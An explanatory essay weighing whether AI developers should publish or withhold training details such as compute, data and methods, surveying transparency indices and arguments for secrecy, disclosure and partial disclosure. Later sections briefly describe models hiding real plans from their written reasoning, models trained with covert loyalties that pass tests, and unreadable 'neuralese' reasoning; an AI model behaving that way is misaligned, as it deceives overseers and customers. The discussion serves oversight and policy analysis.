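# Withholding AI Training Details: Does It Help or Hurt Safety?

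## What AI developers used to publish about training and what they now keep back

Training details describe how a company made an AI model, including how much computing power it used, what text it trained the model on, how large the model is and which methods the engineers used. In 2020, leading AI companies published most of this in research papers. Today frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, publish long documents on test scores and safety checks but very little about how they built the models.

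People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree on whether withholding training details helps. Some hold that it slows the spread of dangerous capabilities and eases competition between companies. Others hold that it does little to stop a determined rival and leaves forecasters, lawmakers and the public largely uninformed. A third group would publish some details and withhold the rest. Much depends on which details are meant, because the term covers things as different as the cost of a training run and the recipe for it.

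### What there is to disclose

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model receives an enormous body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the correct tokens become a little more probable. Developers then train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers, to make it useful. About this process a developer can publish or withhold:

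- Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one basic calculation.
- Cost, in money. A figure may cover only the final run, or also the experiments and salaries behind it.
- Hardware: which chips, how many, and for how long they ran.
- Size, meaning the number of parameters.
- Data: how many tokens, from which sources, in what proportions and after what filtering.
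- Architecture, the way the parameters fit together, such as the number of layers and whether every parameter takes part in processing every token.
- Methods: the training procedures, their settings, and the code that runs them.
- Test curves, which plot performance against compute or against time in training.
- Dates, such as when training began and when staff first used the model internally.

Simple arithmetic ties compute, size and data together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations. Running one token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two. Working out how to adjust each parameter means going back through the model, at roughly twice the price, which makes four more. Hence the rule of thumb:

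training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, and only that fraction counts toward the compute estimate. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities (compute, parameter count and amount of training data) can work out the third, so a developer that wants to hide its compute must also withhold at least one of the other two. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that even a rough dataset size would give outsiders a general idea of the computing resources behind a model.

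Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 10 would have a loss of about 2.3, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues found that when developers divide their compute well between a bigger model and more data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The improvement is small, but the relation held across eight orders of magnitude, so anyone who has the curve can use it to estimate the loss of a much larger model.

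Developers can improve a model by using more compute or through algorithmic progress, which means better methods or data that give the same capability for less training compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the field, gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits this to pruning, deduplicating and curating the data.

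Extra compute and better methods both produce stronger models, so outsiders need the compute figure to tell how much each contributed to an advance. The two run into different limits. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an article with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina for the statistics site Our World in Data, Bachler (2026) points out that chip factories, power plants and grid connections can take years to build, while "know-how" faces no such physical bottleneck.

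### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, is a good example of how much developers used to publish. It gives the model's size (175 billion parameters in 96 layers), the number of training tokens (300 billion), the batch size and learning rate, and the type of chip (V100s in a cluster that Microsoft provided). It also breaks down the training mix by source: 60% filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 22% a collection of linked web pages, 8% from each of two sets of books, and 3% Wikipedia. Training curves are plotted for GPT-3 and seven smaller models. An appendix uses the rule of thumb to calculate the training compute, multiplying 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens to get 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. (This leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, which is typically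 under 10% of the total by the paper's estimate.) OpenAI could also calculate the compute for competitors' models, and the same appendix includes figures for T5, BERT and RoBERTa, which came from Google and Facebook.

Brown and colleagues also admitted that a bug in their filter had left some test material in the training data, and that they could not afford to retrain the model to fix it. But they identified the books in that data only as "Books1" and "Books2", two internet-based collections, so readers could not tell which books GPT-3 had been trained on.

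Three years later, the custom had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said little more than that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then on human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and any further details of its architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

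One graph in the GPT-4 Technical Report shows how carefully OpenAI chose what to disclose. The company wanted to show that it could predict GPT-4's loss in advance. Shortly after training began, it fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where C is compute and c is the part of the loss that more compute can't remove. The prediction was very close. OpenAI published the curve but gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the method worked but not how much compute any of the models used.

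Developers continued to withhold training details after GPT-4. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, describes the documentation for GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 series as a scattered mixture of launch posts, product pages and system cards (safety summaries that come with a release). There are exceptions. OpenAI published loss curves for its base models in November 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year used under 10^26 FLOP.

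### How much has closed

The best-known attempt to measure what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. A "foundation model" is a large general-purpose model. The team draws up 100 yes-or-no indicators and defines what would count as adequate disclosure for each. The indicators cover the resources that went into a model (data, labour, compute), the model itself, and its use after release. The team scores what each company has made public, then gives the company a chance to respond or disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 40 out of 100 across 13 companies, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics, along with how people use the models and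 what effects that use has.

The rise and fall of those averages is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2024 the team began asking companies to submit reports, and much of that year's improvement came from facts that companies published in response. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and added firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which explains part of the drop from 58 to 40. Part of the drop also reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed in 2024 that training its model had taken 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, but gave no such figure in 2025, although it still ranked among the three most open companies. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. IBM's score suggests that the low-scoring companies choose to be so secretive, though IBM is not competing to train the most capable model.

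Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, avoided the problem of changing criteria by applying one fixed set of 24 pretraining indicators to 41 releases. They looked only at models whose parameters anyone can download, where one might expect openness. Across 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, disclosure fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed level in 7. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and the share of each, but its later reports contain no equivalent. DeepSeek's releases fell from 6 points to 3. Only 2 of the 41 releases met the criterion for training compute, though this somewhat overstates the secrecy, because some developers gave chip-hours or a compute budget without enough explanation to earn the point.

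A model can be downloadable without being well documented. Among the releases that Islam and Zaman examined, those that came with parameters but little else averaged about 5 points out of 24. Those whose developers also released training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them, averaged 16. Part of that gap arises because code and data were used both to group the releases and to score them. Data documentation was also often incomplete in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, where only 7 of 39 models came with a full account of how their developers had curated the data.

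### The missing compute figures

*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026), published by Our World in Data in December 2026, describes two charts of training compute. The first covers notable AI models since 1950, but half of them are missing because researchers could not estimate their compute. The missing models are mostly frontier models. The second is a timeline of the leading model at each moment. None of the models on it has a figure reported by its developer, and almost none of the past year's leaders has an outside estimate either. Anthropic's remark about 10^26 FLOP sets an upper limit for most of a year's models but doesn't give a figure for any of them.

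The available estimates come largely from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of models. *Estimation*, the database's documentation, describes the group's methods. If a developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI calculates the number of operations with the rule of thumb. Otherwise, it multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed that real training runs achieve, typically 30 to 50%. For a 2020 OpenAI image model, 2,500 chip-days at 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed 30% utilisation gives about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. When even the hardware is secret, the group can estimate compute from the model's test scores, based on how much compute other models needed to do as well. It warns against using these score-based estimates to study how compute relates to test scores, because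 they already assume a relationship between the two.

Each estimate has a confidence grade. A "confident" figure should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative case, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. The "factor of 30" in the Our World in Data articles comes from the speculative grade. A speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP is compatible with anything from about 3 × 10^23, roughly what GPT-3 took, to about 3 × 10^26.

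Stanford HAI is less concerned, noting that compute "can be estimated independently" and has plainly kept rising. That seems fair for the long-run trend but is much less reassuring for a single new model. Stanford HAI itself concedes that it cannot fully substantiate recent comparisons between American and Chinese models because the American developers have not reported their compute.

### Reasons for secrecy and effects of secrecy

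OpenAI cited competition and safety in the same sentence and did not say how much each had mattered. Developers may have other motives too. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* records that they have begun to sign deals for exclusive access to data, and a company that has paid for exclusivity has little reason to describe what it bought. Copyright is another concern. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and a developer that lists the books in its training data may be giving evidence to the next plaintiff. Some companies may also simply be indifferent to transparency. The Index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking and gain nothing from reaching the top.

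According to Stanford HAI, the most capable models are now also the least transparent. This pattern is consistent with safety, competitive and legal motives for secrecy, so it can't be used to tell which one is at work. The strongest model is the most dangerous one for a malicious group to copy, but it is also the one competitors would most like to copy and copyright lawyers would most like to examine.

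Knowing a company's motive for secrecy would not settle whether the secrecy makes anyone safer. A company that hides a training method purely to protect its profits may still keep it from people who would misuse it. Sincere concern about safety, on the other hand, may achieve nothing if it leads a company to hide how much compute it used, when rivals don't need that figure and the people who lack it are mostly legislators.

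## The case for withholding training details

The safety argument for secrecy is that training details are an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises because true information spreads. A description of a training run can't do much damage on its own, but it may help another, less careful developer build a stronger model sooner.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, defended the company's new policy along these lines the day after it announced GPT-4. In James Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* (2023), an interview for The Verge, he said that it would at some point be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with such models, so it made sense to disclose less as they grew more capable. He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong."

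Anthropic had taken a similar position a week earlier in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which separates safety research from capabilities research. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general or cheaper to train, and Anthropic generally did not publish it because it did not want to speed up progress. The company still gives much the same reason for withholding information. When the outside evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

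### How a published detail helps a rival

Publishing training details most directly saves rivals from repeating failed experiments. If a developer tries twenty changes to its training procedure and publishes the one that works, a rival can get the same benefit by running one experiment instead of twenty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), lists this among the attractions of openness, since researchers at different organisations waste less effort repeating each other's work. For anyone who wants capabilities to grow more slowly, the same saving is a reason to withhold the details.

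A disclosure can also help a rival without describing how a technique works. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), the rulebook of an AI safety start-up, gives five examples of information that staff should presume to be hazardous. Three are code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a theory that leads to such a technique. The other two concern techniques that are already published. Staff were not to reveal that Conjecture had used one of these, or even that it was interested in using one, because that would draw attention to the idea. The literature contains far more proposed improvements than any company can test at scale, so a rival benefits from knowing which ones a serious competitor has chosen to build.

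A company that doesn't know whether a training run ten times larger will produce a much better model also has reason to hesitate before paying for one, and that reason weakens once a competitor publishes the outcome. Compute and cost figures could inform this decision even though they contain no methods, because they show roughly what a given result costs. The split between model size and data shows how the leading company spent its budget. Sutskever made a similar claim about data, telling Vincent that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count.

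Together, these savings reduce the leader's advantage over other developers. Bostrom argues that if all developers have the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be able to build something close to the best model.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were making training roughly three times as efficient each year. At that rate, keeping new methods secret for two years would give a developer an advantage equivalent to ten times as much compute, and four years would give a hundred times. American export controls on chips had raised the price of compute for Chinese developers perhaps threefold, so leaking a single year's worth of methods would cancel out their effect. The calculation assumes that rivals discover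 none of these methods themselves, which favors the case for secrecy.

Aschenbrenner thought companies should protect these "algorithmic secrets" at least as urgently as model weights, the parameters that make up a finished model. A thief who took GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have had one model that was soon out of date, whereas a better training method improves every later run. The essay is mainly about Chinese espionage, but publishing the methods would also give them to China.

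Recent evidence makes training methods look even more valuable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an Anthropic post, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. The post also put most of the year's Claude models under 10^26 FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, used that figure to question one proposal for international control. Under the proposal, developers could safely publish their methods because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may be large enough too. A reply in the same thread pointed out that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models, but perhaps not the strongest ones.

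### Why a careful developer would want a lead

Anthropic and Conjecture stressed that secrecy could have the benefit of slowing progress for everyone. Bostrom thought this a fairly weak reason for secrecy, because a little more or less openness would only modestly affect the overall speed of AI development. He worried more about the gap between the leader and its pursuers.

Bostrom imagines a developer that has finished an extremely capable AI system but needs another six months to build and test a way to control it. If some of that work depends on the details of the finished system, nobody can do that part in advance. A developer with a two-year lead can stop for six months and still be first, but one with a two-month lead can't, and may reasonably fear that whoever overtakes it will skip the work. A lead also matters if making the system safe makes it worse at its job. In Bostrom's example,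 a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept that.

The number of competitors matters, as well as how far behind the leader they are. With enough developers near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, three developers would all hold back 73% of the time, but ten would all do so only 35% of the time.

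Aschenbrenner applied the argument to countries. He argued that a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin for safety, including perhaps six extra months of research at the most dangerous stage. If the lead were only one or two months, the country would be in a headlong race with no such margin.

Anthropic also wanted to be near the front so that it could do safety research. *Core views on AI safety* argues that some of the most serious problems may appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A developer that stayed well behind to avoid speeding up the race would therefore have trouble studying the systems it was worried about. On this view, a safety-minded company has to build powerful models, and it limits the harm of doing so by keeping its methods private.

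### What the case concedes

Bostrom thought that almost any form of openness looked beneficial in the short term. Software and ideas are "non-rival", meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others, so free release lets more people benefit at little extra cost. Over a somewhat longer period, the effect on progress is harder to predict, because companies may invest less in research if competitors can copy the results. Bostrom's best guess was that a developer that chose to be more open would speed up progress somewhat, and that faster progress would do more good than harm for a while.

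The long-term effects of openness were mixed too. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, and it lets outsiders check a developer's safety work. That work may need more checking than capabilities work, because it is easier to fool oneself about a system's safety than about its performance. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else. He objected to publishing science and code late in the race. Anything published long before the critical period would have spread widely by then, so a project could in principle start open and close later. But a promise to share means little if the developer can withdraw it when sharing would matter most.

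Secrecy also hampers the people who practise it. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, there is a 74% chance that all of them will. At 95% each, the chance falls to 21%. The company therefore restricted each secret project to a written list of people, though it acknowledged that researchers do better work when they can discuss their ideas widely. Aschenbrenner was more optimistic. He estimated that only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, and noted that trading firms protect ideas a competitor could learn in an hour's conversation. But another LessWrong post, *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, warns that security strong enough to stop a determined state would slow safety research a lot, along with everything else.

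### Is safety a pretext?

Sutskever's own account is the best evidence for the suspicion that companies use safety as a cover for commercial secrecy. He told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but predicted that this would change. He gave much the same answer the following month, when an interviewer at Stanford asked whether safety or money had driven the decision. He said in STVP's *Open Source vs Closed Source AI* (2024) that the field was in a "competitive phase" and that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the deciding reason.

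There were other reasons for suspicion. Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that its training data contained no pirated material, and Sutskever did not reply. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled the industry, OpenAI's chief executive said OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness and favoured publishing more research, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). The safety reason for withholding details should have become stronger as models improved, but OpenAI's position seemed to soften in response to a competitor.

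Defenders can point out that OpenAI had a safety reason for withholding details before it had a chatbot to protect. In a 2016 email that Willison (2024) quoted, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, in case someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware used its work to build an unsafe system. But the same email recommended sharing everything in the meantime because doing so helped with recruitment, so both the early openness and the later secrecy suited the company's interests.

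Anthropic's early conduct is better evidence of sincerity, because it meant giving up revenue. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research and didn't release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Still, the delay is weak evidence of why Anthropic kept its training recipes secret, since that secrecy protects revenue.

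The pretext objection is strongest as a criticism of how much companies withhold. A company can sincerely fear misuse of its methods and also cite that fear to hide facts that matter mainly in copyright disputes. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but that individual companies should not make such decisions alone.

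### Would a developer spend its lead on safety?

Even a sincere company might use its lead to get further ahead. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak objected that the statement never discussed incentives, although the company's founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made the related point that Anthropic was warning about a commercial race while winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

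Secrecy may even strengthen the incentive to invest in training models. In *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, Jordan imagines a world where anyone can easily steal any model, so few would pay to train one because they would gain little from it. Better protection makes the investment worthwhile, and the same reasoning applies to training methods. If so, secrecy could both widen the leader's lead and speed up the whole field.

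The usual reply is that a lead makes caution possible without guaranteeing it, and that a developer with no lead doesn't have the choice. Anthropic has recently given some evidence that a leader will choose caution. Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but it is much shorter than the six months in Bostrom's example, and smaller-scale research continued during it.

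### What would have to be true

The case for withholding training details depends on several claims about the world, any of which could be false:

- Secrecy keeps the details from the developers who matter. They might instead get them through hiring, theft or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), or work them out for themselves.
- The detail in question would save a rival substantial time or money. This is much easier to believe of a training method than of a total compute figure.
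- The developers in front are more careful than the ones behind them.
- Secrecy adds enough time to the lead for safety work that would not otherwise happen. A few extra weeks may not be enough.
- The leader uses that time for safety even when its investors would prefer a faster release.
- Rivals who can't see the leader's figures don't assume the worst and speed up.

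## The case for publishing training details

The case for secrecy depends on the leading developers judging their own risks well. People who favour disclosure want outsiders to be able to check those judgements, but they disagree about how much outsiders need to see. Their proposals range from disclosing one number per model to opening nearly all frontier research to everyone.

### One number for each model

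Bachler and colleagues at Our World in Data think AI companies should have to report how much compute they use to train their models. The companies already track this figure, so they could publish it immediately. Their leaders have also promised openness. OpenAI's chief executive said in September 2026 that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the public deserved to know what was going on.

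The figure would help outsiders tell how much progress comes from extra compute and how much from better methods. Bachler and colleagues compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when better machines could raise output much further than longer working hours could. They note that compute growth faces political limits, such as export restrictions and local opposition to data centres, as well as physical ones. Progress that comes mainly from better methods could continue quickly and leave governments little time to react.

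A compute total is of little use to a rival, because it shows how much compute the developer used but not how to use it. But it also doesn't show what the model can do or what goals its developer trained it to pursue, so other advocates of disclosure have asked for different information.

### Capabilities and goals without the recipe

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. They agreed about transparency, and the following month they made four proposals in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024):

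- A developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, so that users could tell intended behaviour from faults.
- It would publish its safety case, meaning its argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe. The company could remove trade secrets first, and regulators would not have to approve the document.
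- Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection.

Ball and Kokotajlo argued that companies could not call for democratic decisions about AI while keeping the public ignorant of what they were building. Badly informed voters might support harmful laws, or want no law when one was necessary.

A company could adopt all four proposals and still withhold its architecture, data mix and code. Ball and Kokotajlo said that developers should not have to reveal how they achieved a capability. Rivals would still learn from the announcement that the capability was possible, which might encourage them to pursue it, but a description of the method would save them far more work.

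### Training advanced AI in secret

Kokotajlo made a broader argument the next year in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors or a government shutdown.

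In that situation, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was that the system would have goals its makers hadn't intended and the people in charge would wrongly believe it was safe. Even if the system did what they wanted, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else, and well-meaning people might be tempted to abuse it.

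Kokotajlo previously opposed openness for much the same reason as Bostrom, expecting it to intensify the race and help someone reckless win. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about a secret project through spying, so secrecy would mostly keep information from the American public.

Kokotajlo wanted companies that passed a set capability level to publish their internal test results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they used internally. The companies would also keep a public safety case up to date and let employees criticise it without permission. He estimated that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into analysing safety cases. He did not want companies to release model weights, because terrorists could then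 obtain them.

In the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader objected that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The proposed disclosures might show them which research direction was working, help them raise money and make distillation easier. Another commenter replied that industry insiders and investors already know roughly what is happening, and that keeping rivals further behind improves safety only if the leader then spends more on it. The reply is reasonable, but Kokotajlo's point about Chinese spying doesn't answer the objection, because a second-tier American company could learn a good deal from these disclosures even if China learned almost nothing.

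### The questions outsiders do not know to ask

Ball and Kokotajlo listed the facts they thought companies should disclose. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the outside evaluator METR, doubts that anyone can yet write a complete list. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), she drew on her experience of a METR investigation into whether AI companies might lose control of their models. The investigators had to plan their argument in advance and submit questions that each had an obvious connection to that risk. They could ask whether a model reasoned in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read, instead of in English. All four participating companies said their models did not. But the investigators could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though the answer might have exposed a problem that nobody at METR had thought of.

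The version of *Total research transparency would be nice* on the Effective Altruism Forum includes a comparison by a friend of Cotra's, who likened the situation to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any doors that might be unlocked.

Confidentiality also meant that, for months, only a small group at METR could discuss the companies' answers. When more people could see the redacted answers, they raised considerations that the small group had missed. This is a reason to doubt that giving a few trusted inspectors full access would be enough, since even if they could ask anything, so few people would have a limited range of ideas. The problem for Cotra's argument is that a detailed description of a training process is also what a competitor would most like to read.

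### Evidence before standards

By September 2026, after a series of incidents of AI models misbehaving, many people wanted independent groups to verify that companies were keeping their safety promises. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thought this was premature because the promises were too vague to verify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

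Cotra thinks the industry will eventually need shared technical standards that apply to every company, including those abroad. But people can't write sensible standards until they know what companies currently do about these risks and how well it works. She therefore wants companies and independent investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

Publishing training details could help AI companies try one another's safety methods. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for companies to share detailed information privately, so their researchers mostly learn about one another's safety work from public documents. Those documents rarely contain enough practical detail for another company to try a method on its own models. Publication would also bring in outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from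 rapid progress than a company's employees do. Finally, it would let readers judge whether an evaluator investigated thoroughly or went easy on the company, which they can't do if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

This demand for evidence about risk is narrower than a demand for all training details. The two overlap when companies want to copy each other's safety methods. Bostrom made an exception for safety techniques if publishing them did not reveal too much else, but that condition can be hard to meet because a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product.

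### Opening all the research

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would remove the need to decide which details to release. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI and agree to let each other, and everyone else, see the research. If either objected to something a company was doing, they could discuss a ban.

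Cotra describes "total research transparency", under which the public could see almost anything an AI researcher can see, including training code, architectures and test curves. Outsiders could also buy time in a company's research data centres to run the same experiments as its staff. Model weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers who trained the model. Customers' conversations and some of the training data would also remain private.

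Cotra thinks publishing training details would make rules much easier to enforce, even vague ones. Many AI companies have said that they don't intend to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to leave out its real plans. Several have reported doing some of this training by accident, but at present the public depends on a company to notice its own mistake and admit it. Lawyers would struggle to define "too much", but researchers at a competing company could look at the training run and object while it was happening. They have the expertise to spot a violation and a commercial reason to report it.

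Open records would also help expose secret loyalties. A developer might train a model to covertly serve the developer's interests, then sell it to a government or an army. Such a model could behave normally in every test and act on its loyalty only in a crisis, so customers might never discover the loyalty by using the model. The training process is a better place to look, because somebody has to introduce the loyalty during training. Cotra claims only that total transparency would make this "much harder". That caution is justified because some training data would remain closed to inspection.

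The AI Futures Project also expects openness to ease competitive pressure. Suppose a company is considering an architecture that reasons in neuralese, which might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. The company would gain much less from taking that risk if every competitor could copy the design immediately than if it could keep the design to itself. Being first might still bring some profit, so some incentive would remain. This argument is the reverse of Jordan's point that protecting models from theft makes it worthwhile to invest in them.

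### The price of total transparency

Cotra concedes that under Plan A, governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up most of the value of their intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. A footnote to *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that America's advantage in computing power would probably shrink too, because Plan A also regulates computing power. Cotra expects the world to settle for a more limited plan based on outside auditors, though she thinks this would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

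Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to make the deal fail are the ones that attract China: access to the algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Kokotajlo does not expect the deal to be easy to sell either. He and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview from 80,000 Hours.

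Publication is also hard to undo. Plan A tries to make the agreement reversible by letting each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses, but no one can take back an algorithm that researchers around the world have already read. So the plan's supporters can't treat total transparency as a trial that governments could abandon without loss.

### Is it enough to watch the chips?

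Plan A's defence of publishing frontier algorithms is that anyone using them to build a dangerous system would need enormous numbers of chips, which inspectors can count. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, explains the scheme in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for about 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a government using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

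That decade depends on slow progress in algorithms. If published methods made training three times as efficient every year, the rate Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024, then within four years a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips could do a training run that once needed all of them. Because a hidden project can copy a published method but not a data centre, Plan A would restrict new algorithms and rely on larger training runs for most improvements.

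The AI Futures Project accepts that openness would help covert projects. Its very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would reach them under total transparency, 47% if researchers worked inside guarded sites and published redacted reports, and 14% if researchers could neither leave nor communicate with the outside. It still prefers openness because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage of the plan in which researchers find a way for models to keep learning after release. Everyone sees the breakthrough and can debate its safety, though the plan says it would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

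Some arithmetic supports backslashN's worry that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to train a frontier model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP to train. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, and at 40% of that speed it would take about 2.9 million days to perform 10^26 operations. One version of the Plan A scenario includes a hidden project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, which could complete that run in about six days if the project could link them together.

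So a hidden project of that size could probably reproduce many of today's leading models once it had the methods. That alone does not refute Plan A, because its supporters worry mainly about much more capable systems. They expect a hidden project to fall behind because it would have too few chips for the experiments and larger training runs needed for further progress. In the LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov estimated that if one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and surpassing it would take more.

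Another participant drew the more modest conclusion that hidden projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause could not last as long. That seems right, and the plan's supporters already accept that it has a time limit. Alexander writes that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware. To estimate when that will happen, outsiders need to know how much compute the best models require and how quickly that amount is falling. Most companies still don't publish these figures.

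## The case for sorting details by danger and by public value

Advocates of secrecy and openness often have different details in mind. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard the methods that make training more efficient, and Bachler and colleagues wanted them to publish a compute total, so a company could do both. People who take this third position oppose a single rule for all training details, because some details would help a rival a great deal and teach the public little, while others would do the reverse.

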